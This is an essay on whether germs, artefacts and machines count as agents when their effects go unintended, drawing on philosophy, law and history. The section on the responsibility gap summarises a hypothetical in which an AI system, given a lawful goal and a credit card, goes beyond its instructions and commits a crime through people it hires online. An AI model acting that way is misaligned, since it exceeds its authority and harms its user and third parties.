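The mismatch arises partly because a germ's effects also depend on factors such as how crowded people are, how far they travel and whether they are immune. Measles may infect a handful of people in a town where nearly everyone is vaccinated and thousands in a town where nobody is, but the virus is no more of an agent in the second town.

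### A vaccine that can cause polio

The weakened virus in the oral polio vaccine is a better test of the inference from unintended results to agency than a wild germ is, because people made it. Albert Sabin developed it in the 1950s by growing polioviruses in animal tissue and selecting strains that could multiply in the human gut but rarely damaged nerves. A child who swallows the vaccine usually becomes immune. The child also passes the virus in stools for several weeks, and it can spread to nearby children and immunise them too.

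Only a few changes in the virus's genetic material, RNA, keep it weak. Copying errors occur as the virus multiplies, and some of them undo these changes. Viruses with such errors often multiply faster in the gut, so they soon outnumber the others. If most people in the area are immune, the virus soon runs out of people to infect. But where many children have missed their vaccinations, it can spread from child to child for months and pick up further changes, until it can invade the nervous system and paralyse people as wild poliovirus does.

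Outbreaks of vaccine-derived polio now paralyse more people than the wild virus does. In 2020 they paralysed more than 1,000 people, while the wild virus paralysed 140. In 2024 the figures were roughly 300 and 99. All of these are far below the estimated 350,000 polio cases in 1988, and the oral vaccine is a large part of the reason for the fall.

Sabin did not intend these outbreaks, and neither do the health workers who give children the drops. Health officials foresee them but accept the risk because the vaccine prevents far more paralysis than it causes. If unintended effects made something an independent agent, the vaccine virus would have become one when it regained its virulence. But it gained only the ability to damage nerves. It still drifts, still depends on a cell for everything it needs to multiply, and has no more control over what it does than before. Wild poliovirus does the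 same damage in the same way, and it did not come from a plan that went wrong.

The copying errors that changed the vaccine virus happened by chance. Most made no difference or made the virus worse at multiplying, and the helpful ones spread because the viruses that carried them left more copies. Someone might still say that the virus overcame the limits its makers had set, as a prisoner might pick a lock, but a prisoner who fails with one tool tries another, and no virus particle did anything like this. An *E. coli* cell that swims the wrong way corrects its course within seconds, whereas the poliovirus changed over months without any individual virus correcting anything.

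Since 2021 health workers have been using a new version of the vaccine against type 2 poliovirus, the type behind most of these outbreaks. Its designers altered the RNA so that copying errors are less likely to restore the virus's virulence. If the old vaccine virus was an agent because it escaped its makers' purpose, then making the RNA more stable made the new one less of an agent, even though both viruses drift about and enter cells in the same way. By contrast, removing CheY from *E. coli* would take away most of the cell's control over where it goes, though the person whose gut it lived in would probably never notice. Without CheY the cell can't tumble, so it keeps swimming whether the sugar is ahead of it or behind.

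## Is anything that makes a difference an agent?

Some sociologists and philosophers use the word "agent", or one very like it, for anything that makes a difference to what happens, including printing presses, speed bumps and doors. By this definition, viruses and bacteria are both agents because both can cause epidemics, even though viruses only drift and some bacteria can steer. These scholars have better reasons for using the word so broadly than it might seem.

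### What a door-closer does

*Where are the missing masses?* (Latour, 1992) begins with a notice on a door at La Villette in Paris saying that the "groom", a French name for an automatic door-closer, was on strike. Latour uses the joke to argue that sociologists miss much of what holds a society together because they look only at people.

Latour had already discussed the door-closer in *Mixing Humans with Non-Humans* (1988), which he published under the name Jim Johnson. He suggested working out what a thing does by imagining what people or other things would have to do if it weren't there. Without a door-closer, the managers of a building could ask visitors to shut the door, but some would forget. They could also hire a porter, who would want wages and days off. He calls handing a job like this to a device "delegation."

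Latour counts a thing as an actor if it changes what someone or something else does. A speed bump clearly meets this test. In an example from Latour that Brey discusses, a police officer, a road sign and a speed bump can all enforce a limit of 30 miles an hour, and drivers slow down for the bump even when no officer is on duty.

Door-closers also have unwanted effects. Latour complained that one of them kept out his young nephews and his grandmother, who weren't strong enough to push against it. Its makers presumably meant it to close the door, not to keep people out, but either effect makes it an actor on Latour's test. Because the maker's intention is irrelevant to this test, it gives little support to anyone who wants to infer agency from an unintended result.

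Latour often prefers the word "actant", which he took from semiotics, the study of signs and meaning. In *Glossary*, Jarvis and Buckmaster write that an actant can be anything, provided that somebody grants that it is the source of an action. In a 2014 lecture, *How Better to Register the Agency of Things*, Latour explained that scientists need such a broad idea because they often know what something does before they know what it is. For example, somebody first notices that a pad of cotton absorbs water, and people only later call it "hydrophilic" and treat absorbing water as one of its properties.

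His other example is the discovery in January 1969 that a pulsar in the Crab Nebula gives off flashes of visible light. A tape recorder happened to be running in the observatory. At first the astronomers had only a spike in the middle of a screen, and one of them said it couldn't be real. When a second reading showed the same spike, they began to treat it as the trace of an object that had been there all along.

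Pulsars also show the limits of the word "actant". When Jocelyn Bell Burnell and Antony Hewish found the first one in 1967, they half-jokingly labelled it LGM-1, for "little green men", because a sender might have produced such regular radio pulses. It turned out to be a spinning star. "Actant" covers both the star and the sender, so it suits a researcher who doesn't yet know which one produced the pulses, but it is much less useful for reporting which one did.

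### Experiments that don't go to plan

The sociologist Andrew Pickering reached a similar view by studying physicists. In *The Mangle of Practice* (1995), he described how scientists build an apparatus and then have to wait to see what it does. If it doesn't do what they planned, which he called "resistance", they change the apparatus, their theory or their aims.

Pickering (2024) restated the idea, using as his main example a series of searches for free quarks between the mid-1970s and the late 1980s. Quarks are the particles inside protons and neutrons, and a free one would show up as a charge one-third of an electron's. The physicists floated grains of graphite, and later small steel cylinders, in a magnetic field. They then applied an electric field between two metal plates and worked out the charge on each sample from how it moved.

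The samples repeatedly moved in ways that the physicists' theory of the apparatus didn't predict. According to the theory, for instance, the plates should have been as close together as possible, but at an early stage the physicists got credible results only after moving them further apart. They eventually reported finding no free quarks. They had to keep rebuilding the apparatus, which is hard to explain if we think of an apparatus as a theory in metal and glass. Pickering's explanation is that matter has agency in the sense that it does things, and nobody can specify in advance what it will do.

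This sounds close to the inference from unintended results, since the physicists learned about matter's agency when it surprised them. But Pickering thinks that agency is everywhere, while agents appear and disappear. An apparatus becomes an agent when it is stable enough for people to treat it as the source of a result. That is roughly when it stops surprising them, though he says it may always surprise them again. He also says that in these experiments "all of the purpose was on the human side".

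### A mosquito, a dam and a war

The political theorist Timothy Mitchell shows what historians can gain from this approach in "Can the Mosquito Speak?", a chapter of his book *Rule of Experts* (2002). In 1942 *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that spreads malaria very effectively, reached southern Egypt from Sudan. The epidemic that followed probably killed more than 100,000 people.

Mitchell traces the disaster to a combination of causes. Wartime traffic probably helped the mosquito travel north. The dam at Aswan let farmers irrigate their fields year-round, which left standing water where mosquitoes could breed. It also held back silt that had once fertilised the fields, so farmers had come to depend on imported fertiliser. When the war cut off the supply, harvests fell, and hungry people were more likely to die of malaria.

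No engineer or general planned any of this, and a history made up only of decisions by governments and experts would leave out most of it and give the experts too much credit for how the epidemic ended. By 1945 an eradication campaign had driven the mosquito out of Egypt, and its organisers could present this as a triumph of planning. Mitchell argues that they developed much of their expertise while dealing with the mosquito.

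Still, the mosquito and the dam contributed in different ways. A mosquito flies towards the breath and warmth of a sleeping person, and if villagers drain one pool, she can lay her eggs in another, while the dam stays where it is. Mitchell can explain the high death toll without mentioning this difference, but anyone trying to stop the epidemic would need to know about it.

### Do these authors think objects have intentions?

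Actor-network theorists, as Latour and his colleagues are known, mostly don't claim that machines think like people or decide how to act. In a reprint of Latour's essay on the missing masses, the editors warn readers against this interpretation. The theorists claim that a machine can play a role comparable to a person's, as the door-closer's role is to the porter's.

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek is harder to classify. In 2005 he wrote that things do not have intentions and can't be held responsible for what they do. But in the same book he wrote that technologies have "an intentionality", meaning a tendency to promote a certain kind of use. People write slowly with a fountain pen, for example, so they have time to think a sentence over, while a word processor encourages them to write first and revise later. Verbeek also discusses revolving doors, which their designers meant to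 keep out the wind but which unintentionally keep out people in wheelchairs too. In his later work he located intentionality in people and technologies together, and so partly in the technologies.

In *Material Agency*, Kirchhoff contrasts a strong view, which he finds in Latour, with a weak view, which he shares with Verbeek. On the strong view, if a person and a technology play the same role in producing an activity, their contributions do not differ in principle. On the weak view, we can't explain the activity properly without the technology, but the person's living body contributes something that the technology can't. For example, a blind man can feel the kerb through his cane, but only because he has a sense of touch.

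### Is influence a kind of activity?

Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, reject even Verbeek's view. They agree that technologies have large effects on people and that these may be impossible to foresee, but they deny that this makes technologies active. A path through an Alpine valley also promotes a certain kind of use, since most walkers follow it, but nobody thinks the path has intentions or does anything.

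They give a similar answer to the point that people often use technologies in ways the designer never intended. They say that the telephone was originally a device for people who were hard of hearing. This is doubtful. Alexander Graham Bell did teach deaf pupils, but his 1876 patent was for an improvement in telegraphy. The argument doesn't depend on this history, though. If people find a new use for telephones, we can explain the change by what people wanted, without attributing an intention to the telephone.

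Peterson and Spahn are less convincing when they say that the active party is instead the designer or inventor who decides to make or sell the artefact. An architect who puts a revolving door in a library a century after its invention also makes a decision, and the inventor may be dead by then. They also say that a technology's impact isn't active because it isn't independent of the designer's decision. But it often is independent in one sense, since the designer may not have intended it. The Alpine path example is a better argument, because it shows that something can influence people without being active, whoever made it.

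Peterson and Spahn do think artefacts are morally relevant. They imagine a terrorist who presses a button on a suitcase that he believes contains an atomic bomb. If the bomb is there, ten million people die, and if it isn't, nobody is hurt. They think the two acts differ morally according to most moral theories, although the terrorist's intention is the same. The bomb therefore affects how we should judge the act, but it isn't an agent.

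### Using the same words for people and things

The sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley made a different objection in *Epistemological Chicken* (1992). They criticized "symmetry", the rule that researchers should describe people and things in the same terms. One of their examples was a study by Latour's colleague Michel Callon. It was about three marine scientists who wanted to farm scallops in the bay of Saint-Brieuc in Brittany. Callon wrote that the scientists had to negotiate with the scallops as well as with the fishermen, because the plan depended on scallop larvae attaching to collectors in the water.

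Collins and Yearley asked how a sociologist could know what the scallops did. If he relies on the marine scientists, he gives up his independence from the people he is studying, and if he relies on his own observations, he is only an amateur biologist. Symmetry, which requires him to use the same terms for scientists and scallops, also weakens his account of the scientists. Sociologists usually explain agreement among scientists by their training, their interests and the ways they persuade each other. Scallops have nothing like this, so he has to do without his best explanations of people.

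Callon and Latour replied that the usual approach forces researchers to alternate between "two absurdities": that technology changes society by itself, and that objects have no power and only people do anything. But a researcher can avoid both by saying that people and things matter in different ways. Collins and Yearley's objection does little to weaken Mitchell's argument, for example, because a historian can take facts about mosquitoes from entomologists and still write about generals as people.

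Brey developed an account of this kind in a chapter of *Inside the Politics of Technology* (Harbers, 2005). He thinks symmetry has advantages, since it makes it easy to see that a porter and a door-closer can do the same job, but it loses detail. For example, hotels attach heavy weights to room keys so that guests will hand them in. The weight works partly by being uncomfortable to carry and partly by reminding guests to return the key. A guest with a large handbag can ignore the discomfort but may still notice the reminder. Brey therefore wants to keep the physical and social parts of the explanation separate where possible, and points out that Latour himself often does so.

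### Four senses of "agent"

Some of this disagreement is about what "agent" means. In *The Concept of Agent in Biology* (2023), Okasha distinguishes a minimal sense from three stronger ones, which he calls intelligent, rational and intentional. Pickering quotes the minimal sense as "simply that of doing something or behaving", and notes that the other three all involve goals or purposes. He uses the minimal sense when he says that graphite grains have agency. Peterson and Spahn say that a bomb is not an agent, by which they mean that it doesn't perform intentional actions and isn't morally responsible, so both claims can be true. Brey used both senses. In his 2005 chapter he accepted that humans and nonhumans are all "agents" in that they have a causal or structural role, and in 2014 he denied that artefacts are moral agents.

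A dispute may be verbal if both sides expect the same things to happen. Latour would expect drivers to slow down for a speed bump, and so would Peterson and Spahn. None of them would expect the bump to move if drivers found a way round it.

The choice of words can still matter. Peterson and Spahn worry that holding bombs and gases responsible for atrocities would draw attention away from the people who used them. The dispute with Collins and Yearley is also about more than wording, because it concerns which explanations researchers are allowed to give.

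It is also unclear whether a speed bump is an agent even in the minimal sense. According to Moss's summary of Okasha, a minimal agent needs an internal motive force, and a speed bump has none because all the energy comes from the car. A door-closer is a borderline case, because its spring uses energy stored when somebody pushed the door open. Latour's actants include things without an internal motive force, so his sense of "agent" may be wider than the weakest sense on Okasha's list.

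### Speed bumps, potholes and boulders

If making a difference is enough to make something an agent, then a boulder that has rolled onto a mountain road is as much an agent as a printing press or a plague bacterium, because drivers slow down for it. Peterson and Spahn make a similar point about storms and islands that volcanoes create, which change what a sailor can do at least as much as a new kind of boat does and are no easier to predict or control.

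Some writers try to count artefacts as agents without counting boulders. Brey reports that Powers and Johnson count a speed bump as an agent but not a pothole, though both slow cars down. Their reason is that a designer intended the speed bump to do this. On their view, an artefact gets its agency from the results its designer intended, which is nearly the opposite of inferring agency from unintended results. Brey rejects their conclusion because he thinks only the designers and traffic controllers intend anything, but he makes a similar distinction. He calls an artefact an "accidental" factor if it has a morally important effect that neither its designers nor its users intended, and his example is the pothole.

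The wide sense also makes it hard to say what "independent" means. Latour thinks that nothing acts alone. When he puts on his seat belt, he says, the car, its engineers and the police all help make him do it. If this dependence rules out independence, neither people nor machines are independent agents. If "independent" only means that no maker intended the outcome, the boulder qualifies as easily as any machine, so on either reading the phrase "independent agent" doesn't distinguish a person from a boulder.

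A town council that wants slower traffic could build a speed bump, leave a pothole unrepaired or send a police officer. All three would change what drivers do, so they all pass Latour's test, but only the officer could wave an ambulance through.

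## When does an unintended outcome stop being a person's doing?

People do many things without intending them, so an unintended result may still be the maker's doing, and if it isn't, it may be nobody's. The inference from unintended results to agency is therefore weak insofar as it relies on the assumption that whatever the maker did not intend must be the machine's doing, which it partly does.

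### Three ways to spill coffee

In *Agency*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1971) asked what distinguishes the things a person does from the things that merely happen to him. Grammar doesn't settle the question, because "I contracted malaria" has an active verb but doesn't describe an action. Davidson found a better clue in examples of someone spilling coffee.

A man might spill his coffee on purpose, empty his cup on purpose believing that it holds tea, or spill his coffee because somebody jogs his hand. He spills the coffee in all three cases, but spilling it is his action only in the first two. The man who expected tea did not intentionally spill coffee, but he did intentionally spill what was in his cup, and that was the same event. Davidson concluded that a person is the agent of an event if there is some description of what he did under which he did it intentionally. According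 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers have agreed that action and intention are connected in some such way.

Mistakes count as actions. Nobody can miscalculate a sum on purpose, since that would only be pretending to miscalculate. But a person who gets a sum wrong is still intentionally calculating. If a naval officer torpedoes the *Bismarck* believing it is the *Tirpitz*, sinking the *Bismarck* is also the officer's action.

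We can also describe an action in terms of effects that the person knew nothing about. In one of Davidson's examples, a man moves his finger, which flicks a switch, which turns on a light, which alerts a prowler. We can say that he moved his finger, turned on the light or alerted the prowler, even if he had no idea that anyone was there. Davidson called this the "accordion effect", a term he took from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, because we can stretch the description to include more effects or squeeze it back to the finger movement. He thought that the man's only action is moving his finger, and that the longer descriptions pick out that same movement by what it caused. Once a queen has poured poison into a king's ear, she has nothing more to do to kill him, even though he is not yet dead. By the same reasoning, an engineer may have flooded a cellar even if she finished acting a week before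 her machine flooded it.

An unintended outcome is a person's doing only if it results from something they did intentionally. An officer who presses a button to call for tea, and so fires a torpedo, has sunk any ship it sinks, but not if a wave threw him against the button.

Davidson thought the accordion effect applies only to agents. If Jones hits a ball with a bat and the ball breaks a window, Jones broke the window. We don't say that the bat broke it, although the bat's movement was one of the causes. We do say that the ball broke it, but Davidson took this as shorthand for saying that the ball's motion caused the breakage.

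This is a weak test by itself. People also say that lightning struck a tree, started a fire and burned down a village, extending the description to later effects about as easily as they do for Jones. Davidson admitted that the effect works as a criterion only in some cases and doesn't explain what makes the finger movement an action. On his account, Jones differs from the bat because Jones was doing something intentionally. Most makers meet that condition, since people rarely build and release machines by accident. So an outcome the maker did not intend may still be something the maker did.

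It is hard to say which effects of an action count as things the person did. If people do whatever their actions cause, then Gutenberg divided Western Christendom. Davidson noticed the problem in a footnote about a case in which Jones deliberately gets Smith to shoot Clifford. We certainly wouldn't say that Jones shot Clifford, and we might hesitate to say that he killed him. Davidson didn't pursue the question, but courts have to decide such cases.

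### What breaks the chain?

The best-known account of how they do so is *Causation in the Law* (1959) by the legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* sets it out in three steps:

1. A cause must at least be a condition without which the harm would not have happened, or a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce it.
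2. Most such conditions are only background. Two kinds can be causes: free, informed and voluntary human actions, and abnormal conjunctions of events, which we call coincidences.
3. If a later event of either kind comes between an earlier one and the harm, the earlier one becomes part of the background too.

Pomona College's course notes compare two versions of Hart and Honoré's example of a forest fire started by a cigarette. In the first, someone throws a lighted cigarette into the brush, and the wind revives the flames as they are dying. Wind is normal in a forest, so the fire is still the smoker's doing. In the second, another person deliberately pours petrol on the flames. The fire is then that person's doing, though it would not have happened without the cigarette.

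The wind doesn't break the causal chain, but other natural events can. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man who plants a bomb beside a prison wall to free some inmates, knowing that it will kill the guard on the other side. He lights the fuse and leaves, but it goes out. Then either a passing stranger relights it because he would enjoy an explosion, or lightning does, and the guard dies. Under the standard legal doctrines, the man who planted the bomb did not legally cause the death in either case.

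The death is the stranger's doing if the stranger relit the fuse, but nobody's if lightning did. If we knew only that the bomber did not legally cause the death, we couldn't tell whether another agent had relit the fuse. The argument by elimination has the same problem. Even when a result is no longer the doing of a machine's maker, the machine may have contributed to it as the stranger did or as the lightning did, and we would have to examine the machine to find out which.

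Agents can also intervene without breaking the chain. A stranger's act breaks it only if he acts voluntarily, without coercion and usually intending the harm, and is not very young, insane or very drunk. In the English case of Scott v. Shepherd (1773), Shepherd threw a lighted firework into a crowded market. It landed on a stall, and a man threw it away to protect himself and the goods. It landed on another stall, whose owner did the same, and it then exploded in Scott's face and blinded him in one eye. The court held Shepherd liable. The two men who threw the firework on were agents, since each saw the danger and got rid of it, but the Chief Justice thought that fear for their safety had left them no free choice. Lightning can break the chain even though it is not an agent, so whether a result is still the first person's doing does not depend simply on whether another agent intervened.

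A result can be a person's doing even if no one could have foreseen it. If someone punches a man with an unusually thin skull and the man dies, the law treats the punch as the cause of death, however rare the condition. Courts distinguish between an abnormality that already existed at the time of the act and one that arises afterwards, such as a lightning strike. A hidden fault in a machine when it leaves the factory looks more like the thin skull than the lightning, so the maker's surprise would not by itself stop the result from being the maker's doing.

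Legal theorists disagree about whether the limits of responsibility are a matter of causation. Some hold that the only factual question is whether the harm would have happened without the person's act, and that the rest is a decision about who should pay. Suppose a motorist carelessly injures a pedestrian and the hospital then gives her the wrong treatment. On this view, the court should ask whether the hospital ought to bear that risk, not whether the treatment was abnormal enough to break the chain of causation. Another objection to looking for a break in the chain is that responsibility often fades gradually. Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon may have been necessary for almost everything that has happened in Europe since, but nobody would say he caused a broken window there today.

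Honoré (2005), in an earlier encyclopedia entry also called *Causation in the Law*, agreed that a "break" is not a physical gap in the course of events. He defended the idea partly because people need a limited set of results to count as their own. Without such a limit, a student who passed an exam would have to share the success equally with every parent, teacher and doctor who had made it possible. This seems a good reason to draw a line somewhere, though it doesn't settle where, and it is a reason that concerns people. Whether Honoré or his critics are right, we learn about the people involved, and very little about the bomb, from where a court draws the line.

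Gutenberg's press contributed to the Reformation, but Luther, the printers and the city councils all made free choices after him, so the Reformation was largely their doing and not his. The fact that it was not his doing does not make it the press's.

### The Morris worm

In the autumn of 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell, wrote a worm, a program that could copy itself from computer to computer across the Internet. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show how poor network security was. The worm could break in through errors he had found in an email program and in a program that gave out information about users. It could also guess passwords, or use one computer to get into another that accepted its users without a password.

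Morris meant the worm to spread widely without attracting attention, so it had to use very little of each computer's time. Several copies on one computer would slow it down and eventually crash it, so he made the worm check whether a computer already had a copy and move on if it did. But a programmer could then protect a computer by making it falsely report a copy, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one. Shutting down a computer killed any copies on it, and since most computers were shut down every week or two, he expected the shutdowns to keep copies from building up.

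He badly underestimated how often the worm would query each computer. A computer that received seven queries between shutdowns would gain one extra copy, which would do little harm, but one that received 700 would gain a hundred. Each extra copy also sent out queries, so new copies appeared faster as their number grew. A copy that reached just one infected computer a day would produce another within a week, and the real worm spread far faster than that.

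Morris released the worm on 2 November from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to hide that it came from Cornell. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research facilities crashed or stopped responding. When he saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000.

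The usual estimate that the Morris worm infected about 6,000 computers was a guess. The programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, later wrote that he was there when people came up with it. Someone guessed that the Internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected a tenth of them.

Prosecutors charged Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The relevant part applied to anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and, by doing so, caused damage or prevented people from using them, with losses of at least $1,000. Morris argued that the prosecution had to prove he intended the loss as well as the access. The appeal judges disagreed and upheld his conviction, mainly because of how Congress had changed the wording. Congress had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage in the 1984 version of the law, but in 1986 it put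 "intentionally" before the access only. Morris's sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service, a fine of $10,050 and the cost of his supervision.

The judges were only interpreting a statute, but the offence has the same structure as Davidson's second cup of coffee. Morris intentionally broke into the computers, and by doing that he unintentionally crashed many of them. He wanted the worm to go unnoticed, and the crashes gave it away. His miscalculation was also something he did, as bad arithmetic is in Davidson's account.

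Nothing happened afterwards that Hart and Honoré would count as a break. Nobody tampered with the worm, no freak event altered it, and the computers answered its queries as they normally would. If a rival student had caught a copy, changed the seven to a one and released it again, the crashes would have been largely the rival's doing. If a power surge had happened to make the same change, the crashes might have been nobody's doing. The altered worm would have run the same instructions in both cases, so we can't determine whether it was an agent by asking whose doing the crashes were.

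The worm selected among several ways into a computer, so someone could argue that it had a little independence of control. The evidence would be how it behaved when one way in failed. The crashes are not evidence of independence, because they came from a fixed rule that Morris wrote and the worm followed exactly.

### From deodands to chatbots

Honoré points out that modern law places legal responsibility only on human beings and on bodies it treats as persons, such as companies and states. English law was once less strict about this. From the Middle Ages until 1846, the Crown could claim any object or animal that had caused a person's death. It was called a "deodand", from the Latin for "to be given to God", because the proceeds were originally meant for pious uses. A coroner's jury identified the deodand and set its value, which the owner usually paid to keep it.

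Under the rules, how much was forfeit depended on whether the object was moving. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, explained that if a man climbed the wheel of a standing cart and fell to his death, only the wheel was forfeit. If the cart was moving and ran him over, the Crown could take the whole cart and its load. It isn't clear that jurors thought of carts as guilty, though the distinction looks rather like blaming the cart for what it did. Jurors were certainly not looking for intentions, and they did not have to find that the owner had done anything wrong.

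Railways made the deodand much more expensive. On Christmas Eve 1841, a Great Western train ran into a landslip in Sonning Cutting, near Reading, and several passengers died. The inquest jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and trucks. By then, juries were using an old rule about dangerous objects to punish companies they thought careless. In 1846, Parliament abolished deodands and passed the Fatal Accidents Act, which allowed a dead person's family to claim compensation from whoever had caused the death by a wrongful act or neglect. After that, the courts had to consider what the railway company had done.

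In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), the airline came close to reviving the older way of thinking. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after the journey. It argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

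Air Canada would probably have lost even if its chatbot had been a full agent. Employers are generally liable for what their employees do at work, as Honoré notes, and the keepers of dangerous dogs may have to pay for bites. If a ticket clerk had given Moffatt the same wrong answer, the airline could hardly have avoided liability by arguing that the clerk was an independent agent.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted as Assembly Bill 316, bars people and companies sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI they "developed, modified, or used" from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts reports that the rule took effect on 1 January 2026 and describes it as narrow. Defendants can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm or whether anyone could have foreseen it. According to the summary in AGORA, a collection of AI laws, they can also present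 evidence that other people were at fault. For example, if a delivery robot knocks someone over, its operator can't argue that the robot did it autonomously, but can present evidence that someone else had covered its camera.

The section bars the argument but leaves open whether it is ever true. Its definition of AI even refers to systems that vary in their "level of autonomy". *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, quotes the bill's author as saying that AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide". Coaxing is something an agent does. She evidently saw no conflict between describing AI this way and making companies answer for it. There is none, just as there is none in treating clerks and dogs as agents while holding employers and owners responsible for what they do.

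### If nobody is responsible, did the machine do it?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the most influential argument that nobody is responsible for what some machines do. *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) starts from the idea that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and have enough control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine usually meets this condition, since she decides how it works and can warn users about it. But a machine that learns keeps changing its own rules during use, so neither its maker nor its user can predict what it will do. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, summarises Matthias's conclusion as a choice society has to make between banning such machines and accepting a "responsibility gap".

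Krook's examples are crimes involving several people who each know very little. Suppose a user gives an AI system a lawful goal and a credit card, and the system goes beyond its instructions and commits a crime through people it hires online for small jobs. One collects a parcel without knowing it is stolen. Neither he nor the user has criminal intent, and a court can't convict the AI either, because the law doesn't recognise it as a person.

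The main reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even when they can't predict how it will turn out. A man who keeps a tiger in his garden doesn't know whom it will bite, but he knows it is dangerous. Similarly, a company that can't predict what its machine will do knows this and sells the machine intentionally. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), the philosopher Deborah Johnson added that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on the arrangements people make for responsibility and isn't determined by the machines' complexity. Krook proposes such arrangements, including strict liability, which applies without proof of fault, for users and hired workers who take commonly known risks.

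The reply works better for compensation than for blame. A legislature can always require someone to pay, but that doesn't show the person did anything wrong. If a manufacturer tested its machine thoroughly, warned its customers and fixed every fault it found, and the machine still injured somebody in a way no one could have expected, there may be nobody to blame. The same can happen without learning machines, as when a tyre bursts on a careful driver whose garage checked it that morning.

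Mohr (2020) argues in *What Have We Done?* that people rarely carry out a fixed plan when they develop a technology. They keep changing their aims as they see how the materials and surroundings respond, so he thinks it is disingenuous to plead afterwards that some results were "unintended", and that we should hold people to account whatever they intended. This goes too far as a general rule, since intention often separates a murder from an accident, but it fits machines that stay in use for a long time. A chatbot's first wrong answer may surprise an airline, but if the airline hears about it and leaves the chatbot running, it can't be surprised by another. Mohr also warns that people can mistake their own agency for that of the things they have made, and Air Canada seems to have been inviting the tribunal to make that mistake.

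Even if Matthias is right that nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do, this would not make the machines agents. When lightning relights the fuse, the guard's death is nobody's doing, and we don't treat the lightning as an agent. Matthias's argument depends on the machine not being responsible. If it were an agent that could answer for what it did, somebody would be responsible and there would be no gap. So anyone who cites the gap as proof that a machine is a responsible agent contradicts the argument for the gap.

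A machine could still be an agent of a lesser kind, as a dog or a two-year-old is, without being responsible for anything. But a good legal defence for its owner doesn't show that the machine is an agent, just as it wouldn't show that a dog is. Until the end of 2025, a Californian company could at least try to argue in court that its AI had caused some harm autonomously. It lost that defence on 1 January 2026, although the AI itself hadn't changed.

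## Does a machine that surprises its maker act on its own?

If an engineer designed every part of a machine and still didn't expect what it did, the result may seem to have come from the machine itself. This argument differs slightly from the one about unintended results, because an engineer may have wanted a result without foreseeing it. The debate about it goes back to a remark made before anyone had built an electronic computer.

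### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In one note, reprinted in *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she warned readers not to exaggerate the engine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", though it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

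A century later, the physicist Douglas Hartree quoted Lovelace in a 1949 book to argue against calling computers "electronic brains". According to *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), he had objected to the phrase since 1946 because computers do only what their operators instruct them to do. The British mathematician Alan Turing answered in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought Lovelace's evidence gave her no reason to believe that the engine could think for itself, but didn't prove that it couldn't. He then considered another version of her objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise, and replied that machines often surprised him.

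When machines surprised him, Turing mostly blamed his own hasty calculations. He might assume that the voltage at one point in a circuit was the same as at another, forget that he had only assumed it, and then be surprised by the result of the experiment.

Turing expected a critic to say that when a machine surprised him, the surprise was due to a "creative mental act" of his own and reflected no credit on the machine. He answered that finding something surprising takes as much of a mental act whether the surprise comes from a man, a book or a machine. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that people can surprise us and machines can't. But surprise is a poor test of agency, because a detective novel can surprise everyone who reads it even though the novelist chose the murderer.

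Turing needed only a few surprises to refute the claim that machines "never" surprise us, and he didn't say that surprise proves thought. He also wanted to correct the assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, a report for *Fortune*, Burck (1964) wrote that a computer's conclusions are "the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it". That is true, but nobody knows the best opening move in chess, even though it follows logically from the rules.

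Turing had also written a small program for the computer at Manchester. When someone gave it a sixteen-digit number, it returned another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict new ones. Turing had the program, so he could have worked out any output in advance with some effort. A visitor who saw only the outputs had no way to predict them, although the machine worked the same way for both.

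Another passage in the paper is more relevant to agency. Turing wrote that a machine could observe the results of its own behaviour and modify its programs to achieve some purpose more effectively. Such a machine would have some independence of control, even if it never surprised anyone. For example, it might learn to keep a boiler at the right pressure, just as its makers expected.

### Wiener and Samuel on a draughts program

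By 1960 there was a well-known program that improved in this way. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written it to play draughts, which Americans call checkers. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that it searched through the positions that could follow from the current one, scored them, and adjusted its scoring in the light of the search. In simplified form, the score was a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × (lead in pieces) + w₂ × (lead in available moves) + …

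Suppose a line of play would put the program one piece ahead but leave it with three fewer available moves than its opponent. If w₁ is 4 and w₂ is 1, the position scores 4 − 3 = 1, which is good for the program. If learning raises w₂ to 2, the same position scores 4 − 6 = −2, and the program avoids it. Samuel wrote the rule for changing the weights, but he didn't have to know the right values.

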